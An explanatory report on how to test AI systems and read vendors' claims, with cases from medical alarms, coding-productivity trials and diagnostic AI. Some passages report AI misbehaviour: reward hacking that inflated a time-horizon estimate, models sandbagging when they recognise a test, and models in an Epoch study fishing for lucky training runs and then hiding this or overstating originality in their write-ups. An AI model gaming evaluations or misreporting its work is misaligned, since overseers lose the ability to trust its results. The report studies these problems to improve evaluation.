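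A model's token budget also affects its score. In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the higher limit. Such a result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Other signs that a test understates a model's ability are attempts that stop because the budget ran out, calls to tools the testers forgot to supply, and refusals the testers counted as failures.

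OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attempt costs $50 and one in five works, a success costs $250 on average. A 20% success rate may be enough for a hacker who can see at once whether an attack worked. It would be useless for summarizing patient records, because a doctor would have to read each full record to find out whether its summary was right.

OpenAI asks evaluators of its models to run at least one baseline in Codex, its own coding tool. This is reasonable if customers use Codex, though a regulator comparing several companies' models should check that Codex doesn't favour OpenAI's.

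### The human comparison

The hospital's doctors also make mistakes in their summaries. If 80% of the doctors' summaries would pass, a product with an 85% pass rate could be worth buying even though the vendor's claim of 95% is false. To compare the two, the hospital can ask doctors to summarise the same 40 records in their usual working time, then mix their summaries with the product's before grading.

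Comparisons between a system and people are misleading when the people tested have less time, worse tools or less experience than those who normally do the work. Readers can tell whether this happened only if the testers report who took part and how long they had.

An Anthropic experiment shows how much such details affect the interpretation. The company gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It measured progress as the share closed of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing.

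Two people working for a week might put in 80 to 100 hours, so the agents had eight to ten times as long. The comparison is fair for judging whether a company can afford to have agents do this research, since $18,000 is not much for a research project. It doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a person. Anthropic adds that people chose the problem and the scoring, and that the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

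### How many trials

The doctors find that 34 of the 40 summaries (85%) pass. The vendor could reply that the hospital drew unusually difficult records by chance. A confidence interval shows whether chance is a plausible explanation.

The Wilson interval works well for small samples. If the true pass rate is *p*, chance typically moves the result for *n* records away from *p* by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), called the standard error. The 95% interval contains every value of *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the result.

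If the true rate were 92%, the standard error would be 4.3 percentage points. The result of 85% is 7 points lower, or 1.6 standard errors, so 92% stays in. If the true rate were 95%, the standard error would be 3.4 points and the result would be 2.9 standard errors too low, so 95% drops out. With *r* for the observed rate (0.85) and *z* for 1.96, the two ends of the interval are:

(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

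This gives an interval of about 71% to 93%, which excludes the vendor's claimed 95%. A product with a true rate of 95% would score 85% or lower on 40 records only about 1.4% of the time. A simpler textbook formula, which uses the standard error at the observed 85%, gives 74% to 96% and so would not have ruled out the vendor's claim.

The hospital can reject the claim, but it still doesn't know whether the product's true score is nearer 75% or 90%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but however large it was, it wouldn't correct for doctors who graded too strictly or records that weren't typical.

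Detecting rare failures takes far more trials. Suppose the vendor also says that the assistant never invents an allergy, and the hospital finds no invented allergies in 300 summaries. If the true rate were 1%, the hospital would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a rate of about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the highest rate compatible with no failures is 3 divided by the number of trials.

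| Trials with no failure | Failure rate still possible |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | About 10% |
| 100 | About 3% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |

The rule assumes that the trials are independent. If the hospital had run the same 30 records ten times each, and the assistant tended to treat a given record the same way every time, the 300 summaries would provide little more evidence than 30. Repeated runs are useful for checking whether the product gives the same answer twice.

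Repeated runs also let a company pick the best one. If a system has an even chance of passing each of 40 tasks, its average score is 50%, but the best of ten runs will typically be about 62%. Testers should decide the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

### Reading the transcripts

A score doesn't show how the system earned it, so testers have to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the system did. They look especially for reward hacking, in which a system gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the work. OpenAI cites METR's test of its model GPT-5.4. The first estimate of the model's time horizon was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes were reward hacking, and removing them cut the estimate to about 6 hours.

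Transcripts also show refusals, broken tools and, sometimes, a model failing deliberately because it recognises a test. Nobody can closely read thousands of transcripts, so a sensible compromise is to read a random sample and every surprising success, and to report how many results the review changed.

OpenAI wants published reports to include the claim, the tasks, the system and its tools, the budget, the elicitation methods, and the checks for problems like these. If another team can't repeat the test from the report, the report is missing something important. Developers should meet the same standard when they publish their own results, including results about how much of their research AI now does.

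### Can AI do AI research?

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase. Its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found an earlier Anthropic staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

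In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that, according to the company, its agents do three days' work for every day of work its human researchers do.

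These figures describe AI working alongside people. The research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could make a discovery on its own. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that refines a model after its main training. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running 125 AI chips for a day, and no internet access.

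Epoch scored each model on how much of SDPO's improvement over an existing method the model's own method achieved. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would get 15%. On a generous reading, Sol got 35%. This fell to 15% after Epoch excluded gains outside the task and adjusted for Sol's method making training much slower. Even the remaining improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method produced no improvement.

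The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model that happened to score well). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both also presented their methods as more original than they were. Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Anyone relying on the write-ups would have credited the models with discoveries they had not made.

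By the time Epoch finished, newer models were available whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO. Its write-up never mentioned the method, but the transcript shows it searching the code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. These results are weak evidence about whether models can invent a method, but useful evidence about whether they can implement one, since even models that had memorised SDPO didn't match the original score. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the paper to read.

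This test covers only one task, and it compares the models with SDPO, a published success by human researchers. Most research ideas fail, so a typical researcher given the same 3,000 GPU-hours might not have matched SDPO either. The test is better evidence that these models can't reliably reproduce a good human result than that they are worse than an average researcher.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research questions that have no fixed score to improve. These were the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resembles the data a model was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing for experiments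 and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

Both authors rejected the papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Their weak point was judgement. They began with sensible hypotheses but dropped them after small tests on poor data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, received many of the objections that human reviewers later raised, and responded mostly by adding caveats.

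One objection is that the agents needed a better harness or more money. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers run up coding-agent costs of as much as $23,000 a day, far more than the $3,000 Kirgis and colleagues allowed their agents. But those agents left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. The team also gave them an extra day, and repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, with much the same result.

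Another objection is that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Blind review would have avoided that, but it is unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same submissions disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) that they are known for a particular position in the debate on self-improving AI. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, and they released the reviews. Some of the collaborators' predictions were too pessimistic. Nine of the 11 who answered expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

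The two studies contradict the claim that AI can do research by itself, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had made that claim. OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Anthropic said that large gaps remained in Claude's judgement about goals, which is close to what Kirgis and colleagues found.

Regulators still need to know the conditions behind the companies' figures. In November, according to Udinmwen, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Readers of the September announcement, which described tasks of "a few days", might have expected better results. The difference may be that the September tasks were done "under human direction", and a regulator would need to know how much direction people gave.

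AI can also speed up research a great deal without being able to do all of it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's November assessment of Anthropic estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI. Suppose that half the time in a research project goes on engineering and half on judgement, and AI makes the engineering 100 times faster. The project now takes 50.5% of the original time, so it goes about twice as fast even though AI contributes nothing to the judgement. The split is invented, but the example shows that METR's estimate is compatible with the results of the two failed research tests.

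Newer models have not closed the gap in judgement, at least on the tasks that outsiders have tried. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Epoch gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

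### When independent research understates

Kirgis and colleagues name their models and settings, so readers can see when newer ones have made the result out of date. Many academic papers make this much harder. For *Frontier Lag* (May 2026, revised September), Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers on language models dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. Of these, 18,574 tested a named model on a task in medicine, law, coding, education or science.

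For 12,668 of these papers, they compared the model under test with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. They measured the difference on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one, a wider gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between the tested models and the best ones was growing by about 4 points a year.

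Some researchers test a model that its developer has already replaced, and others test a small, cheap version when a stronger one is available. Many also don't report settings that affect the result. Some models have a reasoning mode, which lets them work through a problem before answering, but only 21.2% of full papers on these models disclosed whether it was on. Only 18.4% of all full papers gave the date of the test.

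Several small weaknesses in a test can together hide much of what a model can do. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, a test with nine weaknesses that each preserve 95% of a model's performance would show only 63% of it. If each preserved 90%, the test would show 39%. The calculation assumes that the weaknesses act independently, which they often don't, so it indicates the direction of the effect but doesn't estimate its size.

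An estimated 52.5% of abstracts generalised from the systems tested to "AI" or language models as a class. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, without reasoning, tools or web search. The study's abstract says that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a regulator then reads in a newspaper that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Most papers didn't state when the tests took place, so the audit estimated the dates. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose better models, so this figure could be too low for the literature as a whole. The audit used a language model to extract the details, mostly from titles and abstracts.

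Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't say which conclusions would change. A stronger model might still fail at the same diagnosis. An agency that wants to rely on an old negative result can ask the researchers for their questions and run them on the current version, with its tools and reasoning switched on. If the researchers have lost the questions or can't say which model they used, the agency should give the study little weight as evidence about current systems.

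An old study can still be the best evidence about a particular product. If a hospital's vendor built its summariser on a small model from 2024 to save money, a careful test of that model is more relevant to the hospital's patients than any result for GPT-6.2 Astra.

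## Measuring what happens in real use

The hospital now knows that roughly 85% of the assistant's summaries pass, but forty graded summaries can't show whether buying the product would help its doctors or patients. Doctors who check every draft against the full record might save no time. If they stop checking, mistakes they would once have caught could reach the patient's next doctor.

AI systems can do much better in tests than in real use. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three chatbots given the problems directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using whatever method they would normally use at home. A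 regulator who saw only the 94.9% figure would have expected a benefit that the people using the chatbots did not get. The chatbots ran on models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out details that people forget to mention.

### Matching the study to the claim

External validation is the natural check on a vendor's claim that its product is accurate. It means testing the system on data or in places its developer did not choose. A hospital can often do this with records it already has, without changing anyone's care. It can also run the product silently for a few weeks, processing live cases without showing anyone the output. This catches problems that don't show up in old records, such as test results that reach the system hours late.

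Testing a claim that the product saves time or lives requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. A randomised controlled trial provides one by randomly choosing which people or tasks get the system. This makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference in results too large to be a fluke must come from the system. If doctors simply chose when to use the record summariser, they might choose the easy patients, and the product would appear to save time even if it saved none. Trials are slow and expensive, though, and the vendor may have replaced the product by the time one finishes.

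Some harms are too rare to show up in any trial, and others appear only when the software or the patients change. To find these, a hospital has to monitor the product after release. For instance, a doctor could grade 50 randomly chosen summaries each month, and staff could be given an easy way to report errors. Because monitoring has no comparison group, it is better for detecting changes than for explaining them.

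### Epic's sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis and can trigger an alarm. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before any outside group had published a large test.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Their main measure was the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance,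 and 1 is perfect. Epic had told hospitals to expect between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

The area under the curve doesn't show what staff on a ward would experience, because that depends on the score at which the alarm goes off. At the setting the researchers examined, 1,000 stays would have produced roughly these results:

| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
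| Alarm | 22 | 159 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 |

The alarm missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and about seven of every eight alerts were false. It also gave little help where doctors most needed it. It flagged some patients whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics, but they made up only 7% of the patients with sepsis.

*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a later review, describes this accuracy as lower than previously reported. Part of the difference may come from how Epic built and tested the model. One input was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, so the model could score well by flagging sepsis that a doctor already suspected. Epic also compared the model's predictions with non-clinical labels, such as billing codes, instead of clinical signs of sepsis.

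One hospital's result doesn't show how the alarm performed everywhere. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the area under the curve in outside tests of the original model ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Epic's figures may have been accurate for the hospitals it used, but it was a mistake to expect the same results at other hospitals.

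### The revised alarm

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the formula with a different type of model, addressed the earlier methodological problems, and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 organisations still had the original, so the old studies remain relevant to them.

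Some of the same researchers tested the new version on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four US health systems (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Epic's own tests at three sites had given an area under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86, and the researchers measured 0.82 to 0.92. This time the results supported the company's figures, and at two of the four systems the model performed better than Epic had reported.

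Wong and colleagues set the alarm at each health system so that it would catch 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. Their results correspond to these approximate numbers for every 1,000 stays:

| Health system | Area under the curve | Sepsis caught | Sepsis missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 25 | 16 | 160 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 38 | 26 | 110 |
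| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 21 | 14 | 60 |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 0.92 | 11 | 7 | 40 |

MetroHealth had the best area under the curve, but only about one in five of its alarms was correct, compared with one in four in Oregon. This was because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth, at 1.8% of stays compared with 6.4% in Oregon. When few patients have a condition, even a small error rate among the healthy majority can produce more false alarms than true ones. A vendor can therefore report an excellent area under the curve for a product whose alarms staff learn to ignore.

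The right alarm setting also varied between hospitals. On a scale of 0 to 100, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. This is a strong reason for each hospital to test the alarm on its own records before switching it on, as Wong and colleagues recommend.

The 60% figure excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, when Epic advises against using scores unless a blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alarm caught only about 42% of the total there. An alarm could probably have done little for someone already that ill on arrival, but a hospital should know about the exclusion before it uses the 60% figure for planning.

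The results also depend on how researchers count. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a typical patient at Michigan had 93 scores, but the table treats each stay as a single success or failure. A nurse looking at one high score wants to know whether the patient will develop sepsis soon. Measured that way, with a limit of four hours, the area under the curve fell to between 0.75 and 0.86, and for every high score followed by sepsis within four hours, between 23 and 68 were not. Hospitals can silence repeat alarms for eight hours, which reduces the number of alarms but doesn't make them more accurate.

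The original model ran silently in the background at all four health systems, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two versions on the same patients. When both were set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of the old version's alarms were correct, compared with 13% to 26% of the new version's. An agency would be unfair to Epic if it cited the 2021 result as evidence about the new version, and too generous if it cited the 2026 result for a hospital still running the old one.

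### From accurate alarms to healthier patients

Once an alarm is in use, it can affect the data used to judge its accuracy. If a doctor responds to it by ordering antibiotics and a blood culture, those orders are part of the definition of sepsis that Wong and colleagues used, so the alarm could help cause itself to be counted as correct. It could also lead a doctor to treat an infection before it damages any organs, and then a useful alarm would be counted as false. The researchers found that sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion unlikely. Running the new version silently first would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on the alarms to care for patients.

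The median warning came 1.9 to 10.3 hours before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, depending on the health system. That is long enough for a doctor to act, but the study was not designed to show whether doctors acted or whether more patients survived.

A randomised trial can show what effect a system has in real use. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned patients in one emergency department to usual care or to usual care plus an early-warning flag for sepsis, which also notified a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the flag and 3.0 hours without it. The trial tested the flag and the pharmacist's involvement together, so a hospital that installs only the software can't assume it will get the same result.

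US regulators have sought more evidence about such tools, though not trials. In September 2022 the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that treated software as a medical device if it raises an alarm for a life-threatening condition, such as sepsis. In December 2023 the US health department finalised a rule, HTI-1, requiring suppliers of certified records software to tell hospitals how they had tested their predictive tools, including any external validation. Two years later the department proposed dropping that requirement. Neither the guidance nor the rule required hospitals to test an alarm on their own patients.

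### METR's trials of AI coding tools

Randomised trials can also go out of date or go wrong, and METR's experiments with programmers did both within about a year. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises the first experiment, in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were leading models in early 2025.

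With AI, the tasks took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. They may have spent more time writing instructions, waiting and correcting the results than they realised.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code that can work through a task alone. It recruited 57 developers, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports the results as changes in task time, so a minus sign means AI made the work faster.

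| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no effect even if taken at face value. METR doesn't think they should be taken at face value, because many developers had come to dislike working without AI.

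Some developers refused to join METR's study because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who joined, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Randomisation can only balance the tasks that people submit. Imagine a developer with ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand. AI makes no difference to six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each. Using AI for everything would reduce the total from 40 hours to 28, a saving of 30%. If the developer holds back three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers seven tasks that take 28 hours by hand and 25 with AI, a saving of only 11%. This result is much too low for the developer's real work, even though the randomisation worked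 perfectly, because of a selection effect, a distortion that comes from who or what ends up in the study.

Other problems made the results harder to interpret:

- METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more of the people who disliked working without AI.
- Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the trial made working without AI look faster than it was.
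- Developers who used agents often did something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.
- Some said that the quality of the finished code, or the amount of documentation, differed with and without AI. A comparison of hours ignores that.

METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence of how much AI had sped people up. Based partly on conversations with participants, it believes that developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, and that the true gain was probably larger than its estimates. Participants' accounts deserve some caution, since METR acknowledges that they can be unreliable, and its first trial found that developers misjudged the effect of AI by about 39 percentage points.

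### Better designs for productivity trials

METR has proposed several ways to continue, but most replace one weakness with another. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade keen AI users to work without AI for a few days. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from withholding tasks, but unfamiliar tasks may not resemble developers' normal work.

Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for all their tasks or for none. Developers would then have no reason to hide particular tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would join, because they might have to work without it for weeks. The trial would also need more participants, because it would compare different developers, who vary greatly in speed, rather than tasks done by the same person.

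METR also plans to use data that developers already produce, better questionnaires, and tests of what agents can do alone. Records of ordinary work avoid the problem of refusal, but they again leave the cause of any change unclear. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, an article updated in October 2026, cites findings from DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, that link AI adoption to faster delivery and less stable software. AI may have caused both, or teams already moving fast may have adopted it first. The same article reports that METR's later estimates were not reliable enough to establish current gains. Its title goes further, because failing to measure a gain is different from showing that there was none.

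### What the 2025 figure can still support

If a vendor advertises in December 2026 that its coding agent makes programmers 30% faster, a regulator can't rebut the claim just by citing METR's finding that AI made them 19% slower. METR studied developers who knew their projects unusually well, using tools that would by then be more than 18 months old. A newcomer might have gained from the same tools, because a model can explain code that an experienced developer already understands. METR itself thinks the effect has probably changed. Its confidence interval also began at 2%, so the slowdown may have been slight even at the time of the study.

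Citing the later −18% as proof that the vendor is right would also be a mistake, because the estimate comes from ten people and its confidence interval includes zero.

METR's first trial still shows that people who use an AI tool every day can be badly wrong about whether it saves them time. The Anthropic staff who estimated in March 2026 that they produced four times as much with Claude had far better tools than the trial's participants, and they may well be right that the gain is large. But a regulator should still ask for evidence other than their impressions. For a specific product, the best evidence would be a recent trial with customers like those in the advertisement, and a record of who declined to take part and why.

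### Microsoft's diagnostic system

In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) announced that the company's system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult published cases, a rate "more than four times higher than a group of experienced physicians". Microsoft published a larger evaluation in *Science* on 22 October 2026 and announced it in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

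MAI-DxO is software that directs another company's language model to play a panel of doctors (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026). In the 2025 version, one member of the panel listed possible diagnoses, one chose tests, one argued against the leading theory, one watched the cost, and one checked the others' work. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft's first paper on the system, reports that MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of models from several companies by an average of 11 percentage points.

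Microsoft built the paper's test from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, turning each into a kind of interview. The system or doctor starts with a short description of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a diagnosis. A second language model, called the Gatekeeper, has the full case and reveals only the information requested. This is a much better test than multiple choice because deciding what to ask is a large part of a doctor's job.

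The comparison with doctors was the weakest part of the 2025 study. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that Microsoft had tested only 21 generalists and had not let them use textbooks or consult colleagues. Microsoft answered part of this objection in the new study. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results:

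| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complex, doctors without reference materials | 83% | 22% |
| Complex, doctors with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

When the doctors could use books and the internet, their score rose by 14 points, and the AI system's score fell from the "more than four times" theirs that Microsoft reported to about 2.3 times. On the more typical cases it was 1.7 times. The advantage shrank as conditions got closer to ordinary practice, though a 33-point lead is still very large. The doctors also worked alone, whereas a patient with a baffling illness would normally see specialists who discuss the case.

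### Limits of simulated patients

The Gatekeeper has the complete case and answers each question clearly, whereas real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and mention the important symptom last. In the 2025 version, it also invented a plausible result when a player ordered a test that the original doctors had never run. This kept the game fair, because a refusal would have hinted that the test was irrelevant, but it meant that some of the evidence was fictional.

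The journal chooses hard, instructive cases, each with a definite answer. Hospitals also see many people with nothing seriously wrong, and a system that is good at finding rare diseases might order needless scans for them. Complex cases can't show how often that would happen. The cases are also published, so a system may have seen them in training, though the 2025 paper set aside the 56 newest cases partly to guard against this.

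Other research makes it less likely that the result is just a product of the simulation. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study published in *Science* in April 2026. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI reasoning model the records of real emergency patients, and the model matched and often outperformed doctors. But doctors and nurses had already examined those patients and recorded their findings, so the model did not have to gather the information itself.

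Sumant Ranji, a physician who directs a centre on diagnosis at the University of California, San Francisco, thinks clinicians still have the advantage here. In UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, he argues that the real test for systems that deal directly with patients will be how well they sort urgent cases from others in the real world, where information is disorganised and incomplete.

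### What a hospital trial would add

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those doctors make independently. According to EconoTimes, the company has given no start date. The study would address two of the main gaps by replacing the Gatekeeper with real patients and including common complaints as well as rare ones. But it would still measure agreement and accuracy, and if the doctors treat patients without seeing the system's advice, it can't show whether the advice would have helped.

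To find out how MAI-DxO performs in real use, a hospital would have to let some doctors use it and compare their patients with other doctors' patients. The hospital should randomly assign the system to shifts or departments rather than to individual patients, because doctors who switched back and forth might carry over what they had learned from it. The researchers could then count serious conditions missed on the first visit, unnecessary tests, and deaths, and measure the time to the right treatment. They should also record how often doctors rejected correct advice or accepted wrong advice, because a system that is right 80% of the time helps only if doctors can tell when it is wrong.

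Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose doctors miss a serious condition in 10% of patients and the hospital hopes that MAI-DxO will cut this to 8%. With *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> for the two rates, a standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference:

7.84 × (*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)²

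This comes to about 3,200 patients in each group. Assigning whole shifts or departments would raise the number further, because patients who see the same doctors tend to have similar results. A busy emergency department could recruit that many within months, but Microsoft would have to keep the system unchanged in the meantime, or the hospital would have to record which version each patient's doctor used.

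## Public testing programmes run by governments

Even a good hospital trial of MAI-DxO would cover one product at one point in time, and a hospital that wanted to compare it with a rival would have to run another trial. Governments can spare buyers some of this work by running a standing public test that any vendor can enter. All entrants face the same tasks and scoring rules, and the test data stay hidden so that vendors can't train on them. Vendors can enter new versions as they come out, and the agency running the test publishes both good and bad results.

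A single study can have some of these features. For example, the Stanford team put the same questions to each legal research tool it tested, but could not keep retesting the tools as vendors released new versions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, has run a standing test of face recognition software for years.

### How NIST tests face recognition

Face recognition software calculates a score for how similar two faces look. One-to-one systems check, for example, whether a traveller is the person in the passport. One-to-many systems search a collection, such as police mugshots, for the person in a photograph.

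NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* describes how to enter one of the tests, which is free and open to developers worldwide. A developer signs an agreement, adapts its software to a programming interface that NIST publishes, and runs a NIST program to check that everything works. It then encrypts the software and sends NIST a link. NIST runs the software itself, so the developer never sees the test images.

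Developers that enter NIST's face recognition tests can't keep poor results private. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) ruled out anonymous entries and stated that NIST would publish the results under the developers' names. Entry is voluntary, but by 2022 NIST had received 814 one-to-one algorithms from 296 developers and 369 one-to-many algorithms from 105, according to Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT*.

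NIST's test images come from US government files, including mugshots, visa photographs and pictures from border crossings. Most of the people in them never agreed to take part in a test. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* covers research alleging that NIST had also used pictures of exploited children. Keeping the images hidden prevents developers from tuning their systems to the test, but it also makes it hard for people to find out that their photographs are included.

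### Two kinds of error

The software can match photographs of two different people (a false match) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a miss). It declares a match when the similarity score is above a threshold, which the owner of the system sets. In a set of slides, Grother, a NIST scientist, describes this choice as a matter of policy. These invented results for one algorithm show why:

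| Threshold | False matches per million pairs of different people | Misses per 1,000 pairs of the same person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 70 | 100 | 5 |
| 80 | 10 | 20 |

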